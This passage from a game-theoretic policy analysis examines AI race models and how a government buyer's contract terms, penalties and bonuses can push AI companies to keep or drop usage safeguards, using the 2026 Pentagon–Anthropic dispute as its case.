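The human results are also a reason to be cautious about sharp thresholds. A version of Han and colleagues' copying model, adapted to this experiment, predicts Unsafe play of 99 percent, 98 percent and 2 percent at the three levels of maximum risk. People's choices did not change between the two higher levels. Adding a lot of random behavior brings the model closer to what people did, but its thresholds then mostly disappear.

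### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan asks how much of the hurry in a race comes from the prize and how much from companies ignoring the danger to others. Using less computing power to make AI more capable leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three racing companies. A company's hurdle is the reduction in risk it requires before accepting one more month of delay, so companies with higher hurdles go faster.

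If a common rule set the same pace for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent per month, which is just the cost of waiting longer for profits. The hurdle for a racing company is 8.3 percent. The gap has two causes:

- Each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. With three companies, this externality triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent.
- Arriving earlier also improves a company's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. Gan gets this figure by multiplying the advantage of a month's head start (0.075), the number of rivals (2), and the prize's share of the industry's eventual value (0.5). A head start of this strength gives a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of the prize, instead of 33 percent.

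Racing companies have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in this scenario, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. Gan removes the causes of this gap one at a time, and the share that the contest for the prize seems to explain depends on the order. If Gan first awards the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helps, the risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap.

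The order matters because the two causes multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. The prize's share, averaged over the two orders, is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and the prize is no longer the larger cause.

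One company slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would, because its two rivals are still racing each other. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one the rule would bring.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months that racing companies take and the 75 percent risk are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months under a common rule is a result. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong the real contest is. If the race at full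 speed takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest can make companies in the model spend half their computing power on research.

### When rivals can see and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that respond to each other's speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

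The firms can race, or they can pace themselves. In the simplest case of pacing, the leader stays at the threshold until its rival catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. Either firm would gain by racing, whatever the other did.
- At a middling level of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.
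- If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

The two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favor pacing.

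At an intermediate level of danger, a firm can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one worked example, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it holds back while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

AI companies also have internal models that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by making a firm's progress visible only after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing lasts only if the delay is short. At lower levels firms don't pace even without a delay, and at higher levels pacing survives any delay. Letting an outside evaluator report on internal models would shorten the delay.

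This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But each team in their model chooses once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives it a reason to cut safety. Firms that can respond to each other can also use the information to check that a rival is holding back.

### What a buyer could change

None of these models includes a buyer, but each contains quantities that a large customer could affect.

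| Model | Size of the prize | How companies divide it | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fixed | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | The points that a careful team gives up |
| Han and colleagues | The final prize B and the benefit b in each round | The fastest takes B; speed decides the shares of b | The cost c, and slower progress |
| Gan | The prize's share of the industry's eventual value | How much a head start improves the odds | Computing power for safety, set at 5 percent |
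| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Profit from a firm's own progress (α) | Profit lost to a rival's progress (β) | None; safety advances by itself at speed g |

Gan finds that if the prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's eventual value, racing companies cut their research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the advantage of a head start, with the prize unchanged, has almost the same effect. So a government that divided its purchases among several suppliers, instead of favoring the first to deliver, might slow a race without spending less. If the prize rises to three-quarters, research reaches the maximum that the model allows and the risk rises to 81 percent. A buyer could have effects this large only if its contracts made up much of the prize.

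Paying for safety does less. When Gan raises every company's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. (For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the pace of the race unchanged.)

In Han and colleagues' short race, the safety cost does not appear in either threshold, so a buyer that reimbursed all of it would change almost nothing. The exact size of the prize also doesn't matter once it is large enough to outweigh the income from each round. To change behavior in this race, a buyer would have to move enough of the reward into steady payments that the income from each round mattered again.

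The models give different results when a buyer makes losing worse for a firm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this raises enmity and makes the winner less safe, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it can have the opposite effect. If the danger above the safety threshold is constant and a rival's progress takes away more of a firm's profit, two racing firms gain less, and pacing becomes possible at a lower level of danger.

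Before the current dispute, *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) recommended taxing AI and using public procurement to reduce what teams stand to gain, raise the amount of research needed to compete, and encourage cooperation. In its model, every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize, so only the most competitive teams take part. A government should find it easier to steer a race with fewer teams.

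Naudé and Dimitri also found that a prize for an intermediate result makes it more likely that someone will build the dominant system, which makes public control more urgent. A military contract for today's models looks a lot like an intermediate prize. Because a contract normally adds to a winner's earnings, its effect depends on the design of the procurement system, which Naudé and Dimitri left to future research. Their proposal also assumes the government wants a safer race, but in his January memo, Hegseth used purchasing power to reward speed.

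### Choosing a model and noticing a bad choice

Before using any race model, an analyst should check who bears the harm when safety fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that compete for customers while using a language model bought from a developer. For example, a travel agency would suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice. Competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. The paper deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, but for everyday errors, an analyst who assumes that competition always weakens safety could get the direction of the effect wrong.

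When most of the harm would fall on others, the choice of model depends on what companies can observe and change. Armstrong and colleagues' model suits a short race in which each company commits to a level of precaution and can't revise it in time. If companies can watch each other and adjust, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better. Han and colleagues' model is useful for comparing a distant prize with steady income, and Gan's for comparing the size of different causes. If two plausible models imply opposite policies, as they can on secrecy, the analyst needs evidence about whether companies can respond in time.

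A poorly chosen model often conflicts with events before the buyer made its demand. Before the Pentagon objected, Anthropic had kept both of its disputed limits while competing with other leading AI companies, so a model in which rivalry alone would have removed them is wrong about this case. The limits probably survived competition because a promise about surveillance doesn't slow development. A reasonable baseline is therefore that a company keeps limits on use until an important customer objects. But rivalry may already have weakened pre-release testing before any buyer gets involved.

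Gan chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed pace of research. If an analyst instead matched it to the companies' actual pace in 2026, government contracts may already have changed that pace. The baseline would then include some of the buyer's influence, and the effect of adding the buyer would look smaller than it is. Evidence from before the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, is a safer basis for the baseline.

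## Add the buyer to the payoff table

Anthropic kept its two disputed limits on use despite competition from other AI companies and the Pentagon's demand. OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic refused. A payoff table can show how a buyer's terms change what each company gains or loses by keeping a safeguard. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's payoffs.

Two similar companies each decide whether to keep a safeguard that the buyer dislikes (Keep) or drop it (Drop). Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

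- The buyer's contract is worth v = 10 in total.
- A company that drops its safeguard bears a cost of its own, c = 4. Staff objections can be part of it. Google walked away from Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after a revolt by its engineers in 2018. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the labs may have feared similar revolts over the Pentagon's terms.
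- Each drop harms both companies by h = 2, including the one that drops. For example, if a customer misuses one company's AI, the public may come to distrust the whole industry.
- A company that holds out alone may suffer a penalty, p = 6.

The table leaves out harm to anyone else because neither company counts it, and that could be most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

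### From a neutral buyer to a prisoner's dilemma

In Table A, the buyer is neutral and splits the contract equally whatever the companies do.

| Table A | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps** | 5, 5 | 3, −1 |
| **Company drops** | −1, 3 | −3, −3 |

If both companies keep, each gets half the contract, or 5. If only one drops, it gets 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 and its rival gets 5 − 2 = 3. If both drop, each gets 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Keep is the dominant choice because it gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does.

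The other tables use the same numbers but different buyer terms. Because the two companies are alike, each table's payoffs fit in one row.

| Table | Buyer's terms | Both keep | Drop alone | Keep alone | Both drop | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Splits the contract regardless | 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 | Both keep |
| B | Reserves the contract for companies that drop, if any do | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 | Both keep |
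| C | As B, and penalizes a lone holdout | 5 | 4 | −8 | −3 | Both keep, or both drop |
| D | As C, and buys nothing if both keep | 0 | 4 | −8 | −3 | Both drop |
| E | As D, but without the penalty | 0 | 4 | −2 | −3 | One drops, one keeps |

In Table B, a company can win the whole contract by dropping, but Keep is still dominant. Winning the other half of the contract adds 5 to the company's payoff, and dropping subtracts 6.

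The penalty in Table C turns the game into a stag hunt. A company that thinks its rival will drop with probability q expects 5 − 13q from keeping and 4 − 7q from dropping, so dropping is better once q is above 1/6. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets q to 1/2, expects −1.5 from keeping and 0.5 from dropping. It will drop, even though each company would be 8 points better off if both kept than if both dropped.

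With these payoffs, a buyer only has to make it seem plausible to a company that there is a 17 percent chance its rival has given in. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs at once to accept "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Each lab therefore had some reason to wonder whether any of the other three had given in.

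Table D is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies drop and get −3, when they could have had 0 if both had kept. With a neutral buyer they would have had 5. Without the penalty, the game becomes chicken (Table E). If its rival keeps, a company does better by dropping, because if both keep, neither gets the contract. If its rival drops, it does better by keeping. Dropping is therefore the better choice unless the company thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to drop.

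### Two inequalities behind every table

Dropping costs a company c + h = 6 in all five tables, because it bears its own cost and its own part of the harm it causes. The harm from a rival's drop is the same whichever choice the company makes, so it cancels out. A company therefore drops when the buyer's terms make dropping worth more than 6, and it has to ask this twice:

- If the rival keeps, drop when (payment for dropping alone) − (payment if both keep) > c + h.
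- If the rival drops, drop when (payment if both drop) − (payment to a lone holdout) + p > c + h.

| Table | Gain from the buyer if the rival keeps | Gain from the buyer if the rival drops | Cost of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Reserving the contract for companies that drop raises both gains by v/2, or 5. In this example, that is not quite enough to make Drop dominant. If the contract were worth more than 12, the reward would be enough on its own, and the buyer would need neither of its other instruments.

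The penalty raises the gain from dropping only when the rival also drops. Any penalty above 1 creates the second equilibrium in Table C. A larger penalty leaves the equilibria unchanged, but a company should then drop at a lower probability that its rival will drop, because that threshold is 1/p. With a penalty of 100, ten times the contract, the threshold is 1 percent. The real penalty in 2026 may have been roughly ten times the contract or more. Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the long-term cost of the designation at tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts, compared with the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's agreement.

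If the buyer refuses to buy anything with the safeguard, the gain from dropping the safeguard rises only when the rival keeps it. The refusal removes the payoff of 5 that each company would otherwise get if both kept the safeguard.

Game theorists call these two pressures greed and fear. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, define greed as the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and fear as the payoff lost by cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) explains that players defect out of greed in chicken, out of fear in a stag hunt, and out of both in a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, the refusal to buy creates the greed and the penalty creates the fear.

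The distinction matters when a buyer relents. Suppose both companies have dropped their safeguards in Table D, and the buyer then agrees to accept safeguards but leaves the penalty in place. The game is now Table C, where both dropping is still an equilibrium because a company that restored its safeguard alone would go from −3 to −8. If the buyer also lifts the penalty, Keep becomes dominant again, provided a company that restores its safeguard gets back the 4 it lost by dropping it. That is doubtful if the 4 represents staff who have left.

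Kitts and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in simulations. In their model, organizations copy whichever neighbor is doing best, and a temporary rise in greed can reduce cooperation even after the payoffs return to their original values. They got comparable results on a network of 2,400 large US corporations linked by shared directors. This is weak support for the point because a handful of AI labs bargaining with one customer is a very different setting. However, the tables give the same result without any copying.

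### When companies should believe the threat

According to *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), a buyer who changes a game through promises must be able to observe what the players chose, and the players must believe it will keep those promises. The outside party in the paper can only offer payments, but a government can also threaten losses. Such threats are harder to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the government.

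In Table D, the buyer refuses to buy if both companies keep their safeguards. Suppose that, even with the safeguards, the AI is worth 10 more to the buyer than its price. Refusing would lose the buyer that 10, so it would do better to give in and buy. Companies that expect it to give in face the payoffs in Table C.

A buyer can make its refusal more believable by finding a third supplier or by limiting its own freedom to back down. Hegseth's January memo partly did the latter by ordering "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios in March that there was nothing to discuss until Anthropic accepted that term. But what counts as a refusal can be flexible. OpenAI got its agreement by accepting the term while announcing limits on the same two subjects.

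The penalty has a similar weakness, because the threat to each company depends on the other's willingness to sell. If the buyer excluded both companies, it would have no supplier left, so none of the tables includes a penalty when both keep. Once one company drops, the buyer can punish the other and still get AI from the one that dropped.

A company may also doubt that the buyer will follow through, or that the courts will allow the penalty. If the company puts the chance of the penalty at t, the expected penalty is 6t. In Table C, it should then drop only when q, the chance that the rival will drop, is above 1/(6t), which is 1/3 when t = 1/2. Below t = 1/6, the threat has no effect on the choice in Table C, and Table D turns into Table E.

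In February 2026 there was good reason to doubt that the military could replace Claude, given how much it relied on the model. Trump's six-month phase-out period ended in late August. On September 10 Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

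Both men had reasons to describe the switch as painless, since Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Palantir is one of the Pentagon's suppliers. The switch still took more than half a year. But the next company to refuse will face a Pentagon that has several models in place and has carried out its threat once. An appeals court has also upheld one of the designations. That company should therefore use a higher t than Anthropic could reasonably have used in February.

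The Pentagon had a good reason to find more suppliers anyway. Michael told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic," because that model might have fallen behind the others. In its memo, the Department of War had already told program managers to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for a third party to replace a component without the main contractor's help. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues for this kind of design because a state whose system is built around an outside supplier's model still depends on that supplier's "continuing policy acceptance," even if the state has negotiated rollback rights and control over model versions.

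Replaceable models protect an operation if a supplier changes its mind. They also mean that the buyer loses less by punishing a holdout, whatever the buyer's reason for wanting replaceable models.

For a threat to work, companies must also believe that complying will spare them. The national security memorandum of June 6, 2026 allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Under wording that broad, a company might drop one safeguard and later lose its contract over something else. In the second inequality, p is only the amount by which dropping the safeguard changes the company's chance of a penalty, so p is zero if the company expects the same treatment either way.

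### What the buyer gains and loses

So far the buyer has been a set of terms. To explain why it would choose one set over another, it needs payoffs of its own. In the equilibria of Tables A, D and E it spends the same 10, so the price cancels out and three things are left to compare:

- Operational value. Say that one supplier without the safeguard is worth 6 to the buyer, because it can use the AI in situations that the safeguard would rule out. A second such supplier is worth another 3 as a backup.
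- Harm. Each drop causes some harm that the buyer counts, such as deaths from an unreliable weapon or a loss of public trust in the armed forces.
- Rivalry with other states, which can make the same AI more valuable.

Leaving out rivalry for now, and setting the buyer's payoff at zero when both companies keep, its payoffs are:

| Harm the buyer counts for each drop | Both keep (A) | One drops (E) | Both drop (D) |
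|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

A buyer that ignores the harm always chooses the terms in Table D. A buyer that counts the harm also chooses D if the harm is below 3 per drop, because a backup is then worth more than the harm from the second drop. If the harm is between 3 and 6, it prefers Table E, with one unrestricted supplier and one holdout. Above 6, it does best by staying neutral.

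The case for D therefore depends on the buyer wanting a second unrestricted model. A buyer that cares about harm and needs only one has no reason to penalize the company that refuses. Michael's point about depending on a single model supports having a backup, but not necessarily an unrestricted one. A buyer might want the backup to be unrestricted to avoid a precedent or to bargain harder over price.

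Suppose a rival state is fielding unrestricted systems, which makes the first unrestricted supplier worth 4 more to the buyer. At a harm of 7, the buyer would then get 3 from Table E and no longer stay neutral. It would still prefer Table D to E only if the harm were below 3, unless the rivalry also made a backup more valuable. But a buyer committed to one policy for every supplier may consider only whether to accept the safeguard everywhere or drive it out everywhere. In that case, it chooses D if the harm is below 4.5 without the rivalry, or below 6.5 with it.

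*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both states. The paper sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to that.

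For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technical uncertainty, the critical cost under the formulas is about 1.6 if the other state pauses and 8.9 if it races. A state that expects its rival to race must therefore see the catastrophe as more than five times as bad before it holds back. If losing is less of a disaster, with the winner's advantage at 0.7 instead of 1, the figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

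These figures don't apply to a contract for today's models, where both the prize and the danger are smaller. But governments do reason this way. In his memo, Hegseth puts speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment, in effect assuming that the rival state will not hold back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a payoff table in which racing is the dominant strategy for both states (3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does). They argue that this table misdescribes the situation because racing makes the other side more likely to race and raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, and because winning may not bring lasting dominance. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think a state can influence what its opponent does.

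If their last point holds, the 4 that the buyer gains from rivalry in the running example would be smaller. If removing safeguards prompts the rival state to remove its own, the buyer loses its advantage but the harm remains. The argument is about a race to general AI, so it applies more clearly to weakened testing of frontier models than to a domestic surveillance clause, which gives a rival state little reason to respond.

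### Fitting the tables to a real dispute

By February 27 the Pentagon's terms looked most like Table D, which predicts that both companies drop, but Anthropic refused. The two companies may have had different costs. With a penalty of 6, a company holds out against a rival that has dropped only if c + h is above 11, so c would have to be above 9, not 4. Anthropic's statement that giving up the limits would erode the company's purpose fits a high c. Alternatively, Anthropic may have thought the penalty was unlikely to be imposed or to survive in court. A single refusal isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters for predicting the next dispute because a court ruling changes t but not c.

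Analysts can also go wrong by treating one table as fixed. The buyer can change its terms, as the Pentagon did over the winter, and small changes in the numbers can produce a different game. Raising the contract from 10 to 13, for example, turns Table B into a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games. Each risk fitted three games on average, partly because the instructions told the model to be inclusive. Still, an analyst should try several plausible values of v, c, h and p before naming the game.

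Leaving out an alternative supplier is a more serious mistake. If a third company has already dropped, the buyer can refuse or penalize both of the others and still have a supplier. Each of those two then has the same prospects as a lone holdout, even if the other also keeps. A table with only two companies would make the buyer's threats look less credible than they are.

The third error is to use the same numbers for limits on use and for testing. Testing costs money, so a company saves by dropping it. Suppose it saves 3, so that c is −3 and c + h is −1. The companies then face a prisoner's dilemma even with a neutral buyer. Each gets 5 if both test and 4 if neither does, but a company that skips the tests alone gets 6 and leaves its rival with 3. If the buyer reserves the contract for companies that test, a company that tests alone gets 8 and one that skips alone gets 1, which makes testing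 the dominant strategy.

The US government has moved in this direction on testing but still rejects suppliers' limits on use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June memorandum brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract, with standards for how reliable, robust and controllable a system must be. The government's terms push the two kinds of safeguard in opposite directions, but an analyst who used a single table for "safety" would have to call the buyer either good or bad for safety overall.

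## Find the buyer's cheapest set of offers

Under Table C's terms, the buyer penalizes a lone holdout, but two companies that trust each other can still both keep their safeguards. The buyer could threaten to buy from neither if they do, but they may not believe the threat. A cheap alternative is to pay one company to drop its safeguards first.

### A bonus for one company

Suppose the buyer offers company A a signing bonus of 1.5 for dropping its safeguard. Company B knows about the bonus but gets only the terms of Table C.

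| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 5, 5 | −8, 4 |
| **A drops** | 5.5, −8 | −1.5, −3 |

A now does better by dropping, whether B keeps or drops. It gets 5.5 instead of 5 if B keeps, and −1.5 instead of −8 if B drops. B can work this out, so it drops too and gets −3 instead of −8. A ends up with −1.5 and B with −3, down from 5 each, so together they have lost 14.5. The buyer has spent only 1.5 more than it was already paying for the contract.

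These are divide-and-conquer offers, which make accepting the best choice for one company whatever the others do. The other companies then accept at little cost to the buyer.

Any bonus above 1 would have been enough. If B keeps, dropping gains A the other half of the contract, worth 5, but costs it 6, so without a bonus A would be 1 worse off. If B drops, A needs no bonus to drop too. In general, the bonus has to exceed c + h − v/2. The penalty has to exceed the same amount to make B follow.

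With three similar companies, the buyer wouldn't need a bonus. Each would get a third of the contract if all three kept, so a company that dropped alone would gain 6.7, more than 6. The penalty would then get the other two to drop as well. In February 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with four labs.

These calculations assume that the companies choose at the same time. If A has to sign first and in public, it can foresee that B will follow and leave it with −1.5. If A also believes that refusing would keep B from dropping, it prefers to refuse and get 5, and only a bonus above 8 would change its mind. But if the buyer will offer B the same bonus when A refuses, B will accept it, getting 5.5 instead of 5, and A will be left with −8. Facing that outcome, A would sign even without a bonus. A small bonus is therefore enough to get A to sign first only if the buyer can offer it to B instead.

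### Why the outcome can be wasteful

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) develops a general theory of such offers. One principal makes offers to several agents, and each agent's payoff depends on everyone's trades with the principal. The theory covers cases such as corporate takeovers, patent licenses and exclusive contracts. In the AI race, the buyer is the principal, the companies are the agents, and a company trades by dropping its safeguard.

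An agent accepts an offer if it does at least as well as it would by refusing while everyone else accepts. The payoff from refusing is its reservation utility. The principal's profit is therefore the total surplus of all the parties minus the sum of the agents' reservation utilities, and the principal can raise it by making the deals more valuable or by making refusal worse. In Table C, each drop lowers the other company's payoff for holding out from 5 to −8, so the buyer has a reason to seek more drops than would be best for the three parties together.

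In the running example, the two drops are wasteful. Two unrestricted suppliers are worth 9 to the buyer, before counting any harm, while the companies lose 16 in total. Each drop accounts for 8 of that: the company that drops loses 4, and both companies lose another 2 each. Even so, a bonus of 1.5 is enough to get both drops.

A cheap offer doesn't prove that dropping was a mistake, though. If an unrestricted supplier were worth more to the buyer than 8 plus the harm it causes, the parties together would gain from the drop, and the low price would only affect how they shared the gain.

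So far, everyone can see every offer. If each agent sees only its own, the principal can't commit to protecting one agent from the deals it makes with others. In one of Segal's examples, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms, and the retail price is 1 minus the total quantity sold. If making and selling the good costs nothing, the joint profit of all three is highest when the total is 1/2, or 1/4 per firm. But once the first firm has bought its 1/4, the manufacturer and the second firm do best by trading 3/8, because the first firm bears part of the loss from the lower price.

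The waste comes from effects on agents who refuse when offers are public, and from effects on agents who accept when offers are private. In Table C, a rival's drop lowers a holdout's payoff by 13 (from 5 to −8), but lowers the payoff of a company that has also dropped by only 7 (from 4 to −3). Exclusive contracts have the same pattern. Segal finds that in such cases private offers generally lead to less waste, and that legal limits on the principal's power to commit could raise welfare. Welfare here counts only the contracting parties, so it leaves out anyone else the AI might harm.

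Each agent also matters less as the number of agents grows. A small shareholder in a takeover, for example, takes the result as given, because one person's shares won't decide it. Segal proves this for cases in which payoffs and offers respond smoothly to the total amount of trade. A principal could try to keep each agent decisive by making the whole deal depend on every acceptance, but this stops working in a large group if each agent has even a small chance of failing to respond and the expected number of failures keeps growing with the group. The few frontier labs are far from this situation, but the many defense contractors that had to decide whether to keep using Claude were closer to it, since hardly any of them could have changed the outcome by holding out.

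### Equal terms and steering

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies the effects of prohibiting a principal from offering different agents different contracts, or from steering them toward the equilibrium it prefers. Both prohibitions reduce total trade if agents are more eager to trade when others trade, but have little or no effect on it if agents are less eager. Both prohibitions also typically reduce waste.

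Table C belongs to the first group. The next table gives the least that the buyer must add to its payments to make both companies drop. A negative number is money it can save by lowering what it pays them. (To avoid ties, it would have to offer very slightly more.)

| | Different offers allowed | Same offer to both |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer can steer the companies** | −10 | −10 |
| **Buyer cannot steer them** | −4 | 2 |

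A buyer that can get each company to expect the other to drop doesn't need to offer a bonus. It can also take back the 5 that each gains from the contract, because dropping would then leave a company with −8, the same as holding out alone. A buyer that can't shape these expectations has to pay one company 1 but can still take 5 from the other. If it must also treat them alike, it has to pay both.

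In this example, an equal-terms rule has no effect by itself, but adding it to a limit on steering raises the buyer's cost by 6. Under Table E's terms, with a refusal to buy but no penalty, the buyer would need to add 2 in all four cases, so unequal offers save money only because of the penalty.

A law can't easily control what companies expect of one another, but companies can affect those expectations by talking. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested a similar situation in an experiment where a seller offered customers exclusive contracts. When the seller had to make every customer the same offer, letting customers communicate made exclusion of a rival seller less likely. When customers could communicate, letting the seller make unequal offers made exclusion more likely. Talking may therefore do little for companies if the buyer can still win one of them over with a better offer.

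### Exclusive contracts and unequal rewards

The experiment was based on a theory in *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), in which a monopolist asks its customers to promise not to buy from a new rival. "Naked" means that nobody offers an efficiency reason for the promise. Chicago School economists had argued that the monopolist couldn't profit from this, because customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains and would demand full compensation.

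Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 of them to operate efficiently. The monopolist only has to sign 86 to exclusive contracts, which leaves 14 for the rival. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so all of them may sign without being paid, even though they would all be better off if they all refused.

The monopolist can also keep the rival out by fully compensating just enough customers and paying the others nothing, if its profit from all customers covers the cost. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed this in 2000, according to *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2015).

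Approaching customers one at a time can make this cheaper, because a buyer that is clearly willing to pay for the last signatures may not have to. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist needs signatures from 90 of its 100 customers. Each customer brings it a profit of 10 and would want 14 to sign. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But once the monopolist has signed 70 customers for 980, it would be willing to pay 280 for the 20 signatures it still needs, since they would secure the profit of 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 realize that they can't stop it, so they sign for nothing, and the total cost stays at 980.

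In a later reply, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive and work only under limited conditions. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, found that the strategy fails if the customers are final consumers who can break the contract and pay damages. It can work if the customers are firms that compete with one another, even if they can do the same. AI companies also compete with one another, so being able to leave a contract later may not protect them.

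Unequal offers can be the cheapest even when the agents are identical. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each lose 1 if both act, and an agent that acts alone loses 2. If the principal pays each agent 1 to act, both acting is an equilibrium, but so is neither acting. To rule out the equilibrium where neither acts, the principal pays one agent 2, so that it acts whatever the other does, and the other then needs only 1. The economist Eyal Winter similarly found in 2004 that the best rewards for identical workers in a team were unequal.

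However, a buyer can sometimes get the same result with equal offers. In Table C, it could promise 1.5 to any company that is the only one to drop. Each company would then do better by dropping whatever the other did, so both would drop and the buyer would owe nothing. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2025) designed a scheme for teams that, unlike Winter's, also reaches the lowest possible cost with equal, public bonuses. Such schemes need payments that depend on what several agents do, but in many real settings a principal can only contract with each agent separately.

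### Whom to approach first

That point about separate contracts comes from *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025), which works out the best order in which to win over agents who differ. When a shared good or harm is at stake, the principal should start with the agents who care least about it. For example, an interest group buying votes starts with voters who care little about the result, or who are poor. An employer paying workers not to join a union starts with those who would gain little from the union, who aren't necessarily the workers it needs most. If all agents care equally, the order makes no difference. Chan assumes that everyone can see the offers.

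In Table C, one company's choice depends on the other's because of the penalty. Chan's rule therefore puts the company that the penalty would hurt less first. The other company will then accept worse terms.

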